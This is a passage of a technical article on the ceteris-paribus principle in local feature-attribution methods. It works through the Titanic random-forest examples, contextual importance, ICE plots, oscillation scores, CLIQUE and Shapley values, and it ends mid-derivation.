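# Holding other input features fixed: the ceteris-paribus principle in local feature-importance explanations

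## What it means to hold the other inputs fixed

A predictive model in machine learning is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as a person's age, income and debts, and returns a number, such as the probability that the person will default on a loan. In a linear model, each feature has a single coefficient that shows how the output changes with that feature. Tree ensembles and deep neural networks perform too many operations for their parameters to be read this way, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explained in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Local explanation methods instead explain one prediction at a time. They assign each feature a number, called its attribution, which is meant to express how much the feature mattered to that prediction.

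In many of these methods, an analyst changes some of the inputs, leaves the others at the values they have in the case under study, runs the model again and compares the outputs. The rule of leaving the others unchanged is called ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things equal". To apply it, the analyst has to decide which new values to give the changed inputs. Once several features change together, it is also no longer obvious which values the others should have.

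### One passenger, one changed value

In this section, f is the trained model and x is the explained instance, the single input whose prediction the analyst wants to explain. In *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of their online textbook on model exploration, Biecek and Burzykowski take x from data on the people aboard the Titanic. The data set, described in *Datasets and models*, has one row for each of 1,317 passengers and 890 crew members. Their models predict survival from seven features: class (or, for the crew, type of duty), sex, age, fare, port of embarkation, number of siblings or spouses aboard, and number of parents or children aboard. The instance, whom they call Henry, is a 47-year-old man who boarded at Cherbourg and travelled alone in first class on a £25 ticket. The model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on the outcome, and its output is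 the share that vote for survival. For Henry, f(x) = 0.246.

Biecek and Burzykowski then changed only his class. The forest returned 0.054 for second class, 0.100 for third class, 0.454 for deck crew, 0.096 for engineering crew and 0.092 for restaurant staff.

Each figure is the forest's output for one row of inputs. The 0.054 is the output for "second class, male, 47, £25, Cherbourg, no relatives aboard". The output falls by 0.192 when first class becomes second class and the other six entries keep Henry's values, and it rises by 0.208 when first class becomes deck crew. A ceteris-paribus comparison is the difference between two outputs whose inputs differ only in one feature or one chosen group of features. The comparison is strict if every unchanged feature also has the explained instance's own value, as here. The gap of 0.400 between deck crew and second class is strict too, although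 neither row is Henry's own, because the six unchanged entries are his in both.

These numbers are one model's predictions for Henry, not survival rates. In the data, the share of survivors among the deck crew was similar to the share in first class, yet switching Henry from first class to deck crew nearly doubles the model's output. The group shares also reflect other differences between first-class passengers and deck crew, such as sex and age, whereas Henry's two rows differ only in class. Crew members have a fare of 0 in the data, so no actual row describes a deck crew member with a £25 ticket. The predictions also vary between models. Biecek and Burzykowski fitted three more to the same data, and for the unchanged Henry a logistic regression returns 0.43, a gradient boosting model 0.31 and a support vector machine 0.18.

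Repeating the change for every value of a feature produces a ceteris-paribus curve. *midr* (2025), a paper on software for the statistical language R, defines the curve as f(u, x without feature j), where u runs over the values of feature j and the other features keep their values from x.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Biecek and Burzykowski illustrate the limit of such results with a model that predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from the details of their treatment. An analyst can change the treatment entry in a patient's row and see how the predicted survival changes, which shows how the model's output depends on its input. Learning how the patient's actual survival would change under another treatment requires a causal model of the disease and its treatment.

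The change in a model's prediction when one input changes can differ greatly from the change in the real outcome. Suppose doctors gave the harsher treatment mainly to the sickest patients, and the records contain no good measure of how sick each patient was. A model fitted to those records may predict worse survival with the harsher treatment even if the treatment helps. Changing the treatment entry would then reproduce the pattern in the records, and the comparison would still describe the model correctly.

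Replacing an input value supports a causal claim only about the software. Chen and colleagues describe the replacement as an intervention on the values "in the computer", not on the things those values represent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data came about. Authors rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even more rarely. Molnar, in *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, advises against a causal reading unless the model itself is causal. He suspects that people are more tempted to read these plots causally than other methods because the plots are so easy to show to non-experts. So the 0.454 is not evidence that Henry would have fared better if he had signed on as a deck hand.

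Local importance concerns one prediction, for example how much Henry's class mattered to his prediction of 0.246, while global importance concerns the model's behaviour over a whole data set. Biecek (2018) notes in *DALEX* that a ceteris-paribus plot differs from its global counterpart, the partial dependence plot, only because it focuses on a single observation.

### Hybrid inputs and the value function

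Many explanation methods replace several values at once with reference values z. These may be one fixed vector, such as all zeros or each feature's average, or rows drawn from a data set. The analyst picks a subset S of the features and builds a hybrid input, which keeps the values of the explained instance x for the features in S and uses reference values for the others. Here Henry is x, a woman from the Titanic data is z, and S contains class and sex.

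| Feature | x (Henry) | z (reference row) | In S? | Hybrid input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | first | third | yes | first |
| Sex | male | female | yes | male |
| Age | 47 | 39 | no | 39 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Fare | £25 | £20.05 | no | £20.05 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Southampton | no | Southampton |

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call the result a composite input and note that it equals z when S is empty and x when S contains every feature. Henry's second-class row is a composite input in which S contains every feature except class, and the reference value for class is "second".

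Taking class out of S in the table makes the hybrid a third-class passenger and changes nothing else, so the two hybrids make a ceteris-paribus comparison for class. The comparison is not strict, because five of the six unchanged entries belong to the woman. It shows how class affects the forest's output for a man of 39 who boarded at Southampton with relatives, and the effect may be different for Henry.

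In a linear model where feature j has coefficient β, moving j from its reference value z_j to the instance's value x_j changes the output by β(x_j − z_j), whatever values the other features are held at. In a forest, the effect of class can differ between a man alone and a man with a family, so the result depends on the values at which the other features are held.

Ceteris paribus is applied to two different questions. *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, another of Biecek and Burzykowski's chapters, has an example that illustrates both. A model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, sex and smoking. A doctor may ask what the predicted risk would be if the patient smoked half as many cigarettes. Changing that one feature and holding the rest fixed answers this question completely. The doctor may also ask how much age, sex and smoking each contributed to the score. Changing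 one feature at a time answers this poorly, because the effect of smoking may depend on age, and the separate effects need not sum to any meaningful total. One-feature changes also explore little of a large input space. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), whose model predicts the abundance of molecules, calls the one-feature change the simplest experiment on a system and judges it substantially less informative when there are many inputs.

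For questions about contribution, the analyst holds a subset S at the instance's values, lets the rest vary over the reference rows and takes the average output. This average is the value function:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\ z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

Here m is the number of reference rows, x_S is the instance's values on the features in S, and the term beside it is the k-th reference row's values on the remaining features. With one fixed reference vector, the sum has a single term. v(S) is f(x) when S contains every feature and the average output over the reference rows when S is empty. Merrick and Taly subtract that average from every value of v, which gives the empty set a value of 0 and leaves the differences between values unchanged. Sarpong and Commey also list a version that averages over the inputs expected given the values in S. In general, it agrees with the formula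 above only if the features are independent.

In Merrick and Taly's smallest model, a removal company's program outputs 1 (recommend) if the applicant is a man who lifts well, and 0 otherwise. Of the applicants, 10% are women who lift badly, 40% are men who lift badly and 50% are men who lift well. The instance being explained is a man who lifts well, and the reference rows are the whole applicant pool.

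With S empty, v is 0.5, the share of applicants whom the program recommends. With only sex in S, v is still 0.5, because every hybrid is male but the 10% that were women before the change still lift badly. With only lifting in S, v is 0.9, because every hybrid lifts well and 90% of them are male. With both in S, v is 1. The marginal contribution of a feature is v(S with the feature added) minus v(S). For sex, it is 0 when S is empty and 0.1 when S contains lifting. A method that reports one attribution for sex has to combine such numbers, as the Shapley value does by averaging over subsets.

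If we replace the pool with a single reference applicant, a woman who lifts badly, the four values become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Sex now contributes 1 once lifting is in S, ten times as much as before, although the program and the man are the same. The reference values are part of the question, and a careless choice can make the answer depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender and an all-zeros reference. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, because his value equals the reference value, but −10 if the data code men as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions. Using an average as the reference removes the dependence on coding, but the reference person is then half male and half female.

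### Averages from random draws

If all 2,207 rows of the Titanic data serve as reference rows, one value of v(S) takes 2,207 evaluations of the forest. Seven features have 128 subsets, so Henry alone requires 282,496 evaluations. Each further feature doubles the number of subsets. Analysts therefore often draw reference rows, subsets or both at random and average over the draws. The sampling error is the difference between this estimate and the value from full enumeration.

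Finding the exact sampling error of an estimate requires doing the enumeration, but its typical size is easy to gauge. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual draws divided by the square root of their number, so halving it requires four times as many draws. According to LibreTexts' *Standard Error of the Mean*, about 68% of sample averages fall within one standard error of the true mean and about 95% within two.

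In the removal company example, with only sex in S, each randomly drawn reference row produces an output of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over 100 draws has a standard error of 0.05, so it falls within 0.1 of the true value of 0.5 about 95% of the time. With 400 draws, the standard error is 0.025.

The same formula works for attributions, provided that the draws are independent and each gives an unbiased estimate of the attribution. Merrick and Taly used it on a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. They computed attributions against each of 100 random reference rows and averaged the results. The hour of the day received an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from −36 to 15. The interval for the working-day feature ran from −1 to 12. Both intervals include zero,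 so 100 draws were too few to settle the sign of either attribution. With the full test set as the reference, the intervals narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day.

A narrow interval shows that the average attribution is estimated precisely, but it doesn't show how much individual attributions vary. Over the full data, the hour's average attribution was only about 3 rentals because large positive and negative values cancelled out. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference rows.

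Taking more draws also does not remove the difference between two analyses that use different reference rows on purpose. Merrick and Taly explained why a model rejected a high-income borrower, first using all loan applications as the reference and then only the accepted ones. The attributions for credit score and income each rose from 0.00 to 0.02, and the attribution for the ratio of debt to income rose from 0.00 to 0.03. The 95% intervals were no wider than 0.0007 either side, so sampling error cannot explain the change. Analysts can also change the reference by accident, because software for SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods, can shorten the list of reference rows with k-means, which groups similar rows and keeps one centre per group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the shortened list as a new reference distribution with its own value function, whereas random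 draws from the training data still estimate the value for the full training data.

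## Changing one feature while the rest stay fixed, from the 1990s

Some of the oldest local explanation methods change one feature of the explained instance at a time and summarize the resulting outputs as a score or a curve, so every comparison strictly holds the other features fixed. These methods do not use the value function, and the number of model runs grows with the number of values each feature can take rather than the number of feature subsets. They differ mainly in how they summarize the outputs.

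### The range of outputs that one feature can produce

Kary Främling, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, developed contextual importance and utility in the mid-1990s to explain neural networks that support decisions with several criteria. *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, an early paper from this work, applies the method to choosing locations where environmental impact matters. Umeå University counts his 1996 doctoral thesis among the first research on explainable AI, but the field took little notice. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) dates the next paper on the method to 2019.

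Let L_j(x) and H_j(x) be the lowest and highest outputs that the model gives when feature j runs over its possible values and the other features keep their values from x. Let L and H be the lowest and highest outputs when all features may vary. Contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) are then

$$\mathrm{CI}_j(x)=\frac{H_j(x)-L_j(x)}{H-L},\qquad \mathrm{CU}_j(x)=\frac{f(x)-L_j(x)}{H_j(x)-L_j(x)}$$

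CI is the share of the whole output range that changing feature j alone can cover for this instance. CU is the position of the current output within that smaller range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The formula for CU applies when higher outputs are better. For a house buyer looking at predicted prices, lower outputs are better, so the scale is reversed.

Främling and colleagues calculate both for the sombrero-shaped function f = sin(r)/r, with r = √(x₁² + x₂²) and each input between −10 and 10. Across these inputs, the output ranges from −0.217 to 1. The instance is (−7.5, −1.5), with an output of 0.128.

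| Input that varies | Lowest output | Highest output | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (x₂ stays at −1.5) | −0.217 | 0.664 | 0.881 / 1.217 = 0.724 | 0.345 / 0.881 = 0.392 |
| x₂ (x₁ stays at −7.5) | −0.091 | 0.128 | 0.219 / 1.217 = 0.18 | 0.219 / 0.219 = 1 |

For this instance, x₁ is about four times as important as x₂. The current value of x₁ is somewhat unfavourable, while x₂ already has its best possible value.

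Främling and colleagues also combine the two numbers into a contextual influence, 2 × CI × (CU − 0.5), which is negative when the current value's utility is below a neutral 0.5. The influence is −0.16 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂, so the two inputs look about equally strong despite the fourfold difference in their importance. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, objects that Shapley values and similar attributions measure influence although people often call them importance. In his example of a student's average grade, a course's credits determine its importance, and the student's mark is the utility. Measuring influence also requires a baseline, such as the average mark of the other students. With that baseline, a student with exactly the average mark in the largest course would get an influence of 0 for it, even though no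 course counts for more.

The objection correctly distinguishes CI, which measures how far the output could move, from an attribution against a baseline, which measures how far the present value has moved it. But a range depends only on its two end points, even if almost nobody has the values that produce them. The forest's output can range from 0 to 1, and changing Henry's class moves it between 0.054 for second class and 0.454 for deck crew, which gives a CI of 0.400. The other categories could take any outputs between those two without changing the result.

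To estimate the range for a numerical feature, Främling runs the model at the instance's own value, at the feature's minimum and maximum, and at random values in between. If the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, the two extremes give the exact range. Otherwise, the random values may miss a peak or a trough, making the estimated range too narrow.

### The prediction minus an average

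Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, used an average in place of the two end points. They replaced one feature's value by each of its possible values in turn, averaged the predicted probabilities with each value weighted by its frequency, and subtracted the average from the original prediction:

$$d_j(x)=p(y\mid x)-\sum_{u}P(x_j=u)\;p(y\mid x\text{ with }x_j=u)$$

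The average serves as the classifier's prediction when feature j is unknown. If v is the value function with the data set as reference rows, d_j is v(all features) minus v(all features except j). This is feature j's marginal contribution to the set of all other features. For the removal company's applicant, d_j is 0.1 for sex and 0.5 for lifting.

They scored the gap between the two probabilities as a plain difference, a difference of logarithms (information, in bits), or a difference of log-odds, which they called the weight of evidence. The choice of score can change which feature ranks first. Suppose making one feature unknown lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and for another prediction the drop is from 0.99 to 0.90.

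| Score | From 0.9 to 0.5 | From 0.99 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Difference in information (base 2) | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Difference in log-odds (base 2) | 3.17 | 3.46 |

In log-odds, the smaller drop is the larger effect because it cuts the odds from 99 to 9, a factor of 11, while the other drop cuts them by a factor of 9. Log-odds are infinite when the probability is exactly 0 or 1, so this score also needs a small correction at those values.

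The method requires roughly one model run per feature. With four binary features, explaining one instance takes five runs, one on the original input and one with each feature changed, so the method tests five of the 16 possible inputs.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's example of where this economy fails has four such features. The class C is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and A4 plays no part. If both values of every feature are equally common, the method gives these results for two instances:

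| Changed feature | (1,0,0,1), output 1: output after the change | Difference | (0,0,1,0), output 0: output after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For (1,0,0,1), the three relevant features sensibly receive equal scores and A4 receives none. In (0,0,1,0), both conditions for C fail, since A1 is 0 and A2 differs from A3. Changing one feature can fix only one condition, so no single change alters the output and every feature scores 0. The explanation does not distinguish A4, which never matters, from the three features that produced the result. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko named this the main weakness of their method. The inputs to a two-input OR also score 0 when both are 1, because either input alone keeps the output at 1.

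The scores also do not sum to the difference between an instance's output and the average output, which is 0.25 over all 16 inputs. The output for (1,0,0,1) is 0.75 above that average, but its scores sum to 1.5. The output for (0,0,1,0) is 0.25 below the average, but its scores sum to 0. A different summary would not help with (0,0,1,0), because its output does not vary when any one feature changes. Contextual importance is therefore also 0 for all four features, and contextual utility becomes 0 divided by 0.

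### Curves for every row of the data

A single score discards the shape of the response. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed to draw the whole curve, and to draw one for every row in the data. They called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Their algorithm has two loops:

1. Take row i and fix all its columns except feature j.
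2. Insert each of the N observed values of j into that row, run the model each time and record the output. The N outputs form row i's curve.
3. Repeat both steps for all N rows.

Each line in the plot is a ceteris-paribus curve. For a dataset of N rows, plotting one feature takes up to N² model runs, or a million for 1,000 rows. The average of the N curves is the partial dependence curve, which analysts had used since 2001 to describe a feature's effect on a model as a whole.

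Goldstein and colleagues built a case in which this average misleads. They generated 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3\ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

where each X is uniform between −1 and 1 and the indicator is 1 when X₃ is at least 0. The slope of X₂ is therefore −5 for half of the rows and +5 for the other half. Two instances with X₁ = 0 are enough to see what happens to the average:

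| Expected output at | X₂ = −1 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance with X₃ = 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Instance with X₃ = −0.5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Goldstein and colleagues fitted a gradient boosting model to the data, its partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat. In the ICE plot of the same model, some lines clearly rose and others clearly fell. Anyone using the flat average to explain a single prediction would have concluded that X₂ was irrelevant to it, although X₂ can move every prediction by about 10.

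In real data the curves usually start at different heights, so their slopes are hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its value at a common point, usually the feature's minimum. All curves then start at 0, and the height at any later point is the change since the start. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve. If the model f is additive in the feature, meaning that it can be written as g(x_j) plus a function h of the other features, the ICE curves are parallel and the slope curves coincide. Curves with different shapes therefore indicate an interaction.

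They applied this to a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted a depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other characteristics. The average curve was flat, as if treatment made no difference. The centred individual curves ended between 3 points below and 3 points above their start, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

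Goldstein and colleagues suggest that such a curve lets a researcher see how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. That claim goes beyond the curve, which contains only two outputs of a model. The model explained about 40% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, and some of the crossing lines could be noise. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 data sets in which treatment had a purely additive effect, fitted the same kind of model to each and hid the real plot among the simulated ones. The real plot was easy to pick out, which would happen by chance one time in 20. In a second test, on the acidity of white wine, a simulated plot looked much like the real one, and they claimed only modest evidence of an interaction. So a flexible model can produce curves of different shapes even when the process behind the data has no interaction, although the curves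 still describe the model correctly.

Averaging causes a milder version of the same problem for the Titanic forest. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, compares the age curves of 25 people with their mean. The mean falls steeply between ages 2 and 18, as most of the curves do, but five curves at the top of the plot have a different shape. Biecek and Burzykowski suggest averaging within groups instead. They either cluster the curves by shape, which doesn't identify the feature that separates the clusters, or split the people by a feature that the analyst suspects affects the shape. Splitting by sex shows that the forest's predictions vary less with age for women than for men.

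Analysts still use the method. Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich (2026) released version 1.2 of *ICEbox*, their R package for these plots, in January 2026.

### From a curve back to a score

A model with hundreds of features yields hundreds of curves per instance, and someone has to decide which ones to look at. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, from the same textbook, ranks them by how far each curve strays from the instance's own prediction. The score is the average absolute distance between the two:

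$$\mathrm{osc}_j(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big|f(u_l,\,x_{-j})-f(x)\big|$$

Here u₁ to u_k are the values at which the analyst evaluates feature j, and x_{−j} stands for the instance's values on all other features. The score is 0 when the curve is flat.

The oscillation score uses absolute values, unlike the 2008 difference. Take the model f = x₁ × x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the instance (0.5, 1). As x₁ varies, the output equals x₁ and ranges from 0 to 1, so the contextual importance of x₁ is 1. The average output along the curve is 0.5, which equals the current prediction, so the 2008 difference is 0. The oscillation score is 0.25. The 2008 difference is 0 whenever the prediction for an instance equals the average of its curve, however steep the curve is.

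For Henry's class, the six outputs given earlier lead to three different numbers, with every category weighted equally:

| Summary of the curve | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual importance | (0.454 − 0.054) / (1 − 0) | 0.400 |
| Prediction minus average | 0.246 − 0.174 | 0.072 |
| Oscillation | average distance from 0.246 | 0.142 |

The difference is small because the rise for deck crew partly offsets the fall for the other categories. All three results are correct and describe the same six outputs, so analysts need to state how they calculated a score.

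The weights given to a feature's values also affect its score. Biecek and Burzykowski first gave every distinct value of a feature the same weight. Henry's sex then scored 0.337, the number of siblings or spouses aboard 0.169, age 0.167, class 0.143 (with one more crew category than in the table above), fare 0.099, port 0.024 and the number of parents or children 0.010. Sex has two values, and Henry's own is at distance 0, so the score for sex is half the distance to the other value. The forest's output for a woman with all of Henry's other values is therefore 0.674 away from his, at 0.920.

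Weighting the values by their frequency in the data reduced the importance of the number of siblings or spouses relative to the other features. Most people aboard had none, and equal weights had given the rare large values a strong influence on the result. Biecek and Burzykowski prefer frequency weights when there are enough data to estimate the frequencies well and the distribution is uneven, and equal weights when speed matters more.

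Oscillation scores have no sign, so the user still has to check the curve to see whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction. The scores also don't add up to the prediction. Henry's seven scores sum to 0.949, while his prediction is 0.246. Zero scores are again a problem. For f = x₁ × x₂ at (0, 0), both curves are flat and both features score 0, although the output would be 1 if both inputs were 1.

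### Scoring the error instead of the output

Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Model agnostic local variable importance for locally dependent relationships*, brought the one-feature change back as a deliberate alternative to SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's outputs on altered inputs, with more weight on those close to the instance. Bladen and colleagues call their own method CLIQUE. Its score for feature j in row i is

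$$V_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(\hat f(x_i\text{ with }x_{ij}=q_m),\,y_i\big)-\ell\big(\hat f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where q₁ to q_M are evenly spaced quantiles of the feature, y_i is the true outcome and ℓ is a measure of error. In words, it is how much the model's error grows, on average, when other values replace the feature's own. The predictions come from cross-validation: for each row, Bladen and colleagues use a model that they trained without that row. Strictly speaking, the scores describe these sibling models, which share the settings of the final model, and not the final model itself.

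Methods that work with errors need only a single score for a classifier with ten classes, whereas methods that explain predictions need one explanation per class. However, error-based methods cannot score a new case until its outcome is known.

Bladen and colleagues tested CLIQUE on simulated data in which they knew where each feature matters. In the simplest test, the outcome is 1 if features a and b both exceed −1/3 and 0 otherwise, and a third feature has no effect. All three are uniform between −1 and 1. They trained a random forest on 400 observations and scored each feature with M = 25 quantiles. When b is below −1/3, the outcome is 0 regardless of a. The CLIQUE scores for a were practically zero in that region and clearly positive elsewhere. SHAP, computed with the R package treeshap, separated the two regions but still gave non-zero values to a where it had no effect. The LIME scores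 for a did not visibly differ between the regions. Two further tests, one with a boosted model and one with a numerical outcome, gave similar results.

Bladen and colleagues describe the non-zero values as a failure of SHAP and LIME to capture local relationships. For SHAP, at least, the values follow from its definition. Suppose a model has learned the rule perfectly and the instance has a = 0.5 and b = −0.8. Each feature exceeds −1/3 with probability 2/3, so v is 4/9 when S is empty, 2/3 when S contains only a, and 0 whenever S contains b. The marginal contribution of a is therefore 2/9 when S is empty and 0 when S contains b. The Shapley value of a is the average of the two, 1/9. This value is exact, so more sampling would not bring it to zero. It is non-zero because SHAP also uses hybrid inputs in which b no longer has the instance's value, and a matters for some of those.

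CLIQUE makes only strict comparisons, so it returns zero for a and repeats the problem of 2008. If a and b are both below −1/3, changing either one alone does not alter the output of a perfect model, so both features score 0. This corner covers one ninth of the possible pairs of a and b. Bladen and colleagues list as a desirable property that a feature scores near 0 if altering it does not affect the output. Any method with that property gives both features scores near 0 in this corner, even though together they hold the output at 0.

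Real data come with no known correct importance scores to compare against. In a survey of a lichen species in the Pacific Northwest, the CLIQUE score for conifer age was 11.25 times as high when the minimum-temperature variable was above 65 as when it was below. For the average size of the SHAP values, the ratio was 3.52. Bladen and colleagues find the larger contrast plausible because the lichen struggles in the cold whatever the age of the conifers. That supports their reading of the interaction, but it cannot show that 11.25 is more accurate than 3.52.

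### Joint changes

A one-feature curve shows the model's exact output along one line through the input space. If the analyst runs the model at every value of the feature, the curve has no sampling error and uses no simplified substitute model.

Each curve shows the model's output only as one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. For the instance (0,0,1,0), the curves for all four features cover five of the 16 possible inputs, including the instance itself, and the output is 0 for all five. A model that always returns 0 would produce the same curves, even though the rule for C returns 1 for four of the other 11 inputs.

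Adding the separate effects works only for additive models. Changing Henry's sex raises the forest's output by 0.674, and changing his class to deck crew raises it by 0.208. If these effects added up, a woman in the deck crew would have a prediction of 1.128, but a share of votes cannot exceed 1. The two features must therefore interact, but her actual prediction cannot be determined from the curves. It requires running the forest once more with both entries changed.

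*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* recommends two-dimensional profiles, which vary two features together, and Främling defines contextual importance for groups of features as well as for single ones. Either method solves the Boolean example, because letting A1 and A2 vary together in (0,0,1,0) takes the output from 0 to 1. The pair therefore has a contextual importance of 1, although each feature alone has 0. But checking every group can take many model runs. Henry's seven features form 21 pairs, and one pair of numerical features takes 10,201 runs at the 101 grid points per feature that Biecek and Burzykowski's software uses by default. Checking pairs may not be enough either. If the output is 1 only when three inputs are all 1, and the instance has 0 for each of them, every pair still scores 0.

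## Averaging over subsets of features, and why the subsets are sampled, from 2009

Changing every possible group of features reveals any joint effect, however many features it involves. Štrumbelj and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2009. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) linked the idea to a known formula from game theory and replaced the full calculation with random sampling. The new method corrects the main weakness of the 2008 method, which Kononenko co-developed and which makes one feature unknown at a time.

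### Two inputs that each suffice

Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the weakness with the expression "1 OR 1". The model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. For the instance (1, 1), changing one input at a time gives both inputs a score of 0, because the other input keeps the output at 1.

Two inputs have four subsets. The reference rows are the four possible inputs, with equal weight:

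| S | Hybrid inputs | v(S) | Δ(S) = v(S) − v(empty set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 | 0 |
| first input | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 |
| second input | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 |

Δ(S) is the change in the expected output when the values in S become known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then define the interaction I(S) as the part of Δ(S) that the smaller subsets within S do not already account for:

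- I(first) = 1/4
- I(second) = 1/4
- I(both) = Δ(both) − I(first) − I(second) = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4

The interaction is negative because either input alone determines the output, so the second adds nothing. Each feature's attribution is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it. Each input's attribution is therefore 1/4 + (−1/4)/2 = 1/8. The two attributions sum to 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4.

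The 2008 method compares only the last row of the table with the two rows above it, and all three have the same value. The increase from 3/4 to 1 happens between the empty set and the single inputs.

The calculation also works for the Boolean rule from the 2008 paper, in which the output is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and A4 has no effect. For the instance (0,0,1,0), changing one feature at a time gave all four features a contribution of 0. Averaging over subsets gives −1/6 for A1, −1/24 each for A2 and A3, and 0 for A4. These sum to −1/4, as they should, because the output is 0 and the average output is 1/4. A1 has the largest contribution because its value alone forces the output to 0, whereas the value of A2 matters only if A3 is known and A1 is not.

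### The Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that these shares are the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. For n features, with N the set of all of them and s the number of features in S, it is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature j. With two features, both weights are 1/2. For "1 OR 1", the marginal contribution is 1/4 when S is empty and 0 when S contains the other input, so their average is again 1/8.

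Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the instance's output minus the average output over the reference rows.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives 0.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

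The 2008 difference satisfies the last three axioms but not efficiency, so its scores could sum to 1.5 when the output was 0.75 above average.

The axioms do not determine the value function, so two analysts with different reference rows can each obtain the unique fair division and still disagree. The axioms also assume that the analyst wants a division. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, argues that users of a model usually want to know how the features affect the output, and that additive shares can mislead when the model is not additive. Two attributions of 1/8 do not show that either input alone would have been enough.

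The Shapley value is also an average over orderings. For each reference row and each ordering of the features, the features switch one by one from the reference row's values to the instance's. Feature j's attribution is the average change in the output when j switches, over all n! orderings and all reference rows. The weight on a subset S is the fraction of orderings that place exactly the features in S before j, which is s!(n−s−1)!/n!.

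Biecek and Burzykowski averaged over 25 random orderings for Henry, whose prediction is 0.246:

| Feature | Mean contribution | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.159 | 0.121 | 0.232 |
| Sex | −0.127 | −0.157 | −0.101 |
| Age | −0.060 | −0.149 | −0.005 |
| Port | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| Siblings or spouses | −0.009 | −0.036 | 0.008 |
| Parents or children | −0.005 | −0.028 | 0.003 |
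| Fare | 0.002 | −0.032 | 0.070 |

The means sum to 0.011, so the forest's average output is about 0.235. Henry's prediction is close to average because his class and port offset his sex and age. The number of siblings or spouses ranks fifth for him here, but it ranked second under the oscillation scores, which weighted every distinct value equally.

The last two columns show how much a feature's contribution depends on which features have already switched. Sex lowers the output in every ordering, while fare lowers it in some and raises it in others. Fare's mean contribution is 0.002, and 25 of the 5,040 possible orderings are too few to establish its sign. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, the contributions of class and fare both changed sign with the ordering. Biecek and Burzykowski advise caution with the boy's separate attributions for these features because the two interact.

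### The share of strict comparisons

For a single reference row, each marginal contribution is the difference between the model's outputs for two hybrid inputs that differ only in feature j. Every term of a Shapley value is therefore a ceteris-paribus comparison.

The comparison is strict only if S contains all the other features. Then s = n − 1, and the weight is

$$\frac{(n-1)!\;0!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n}$$

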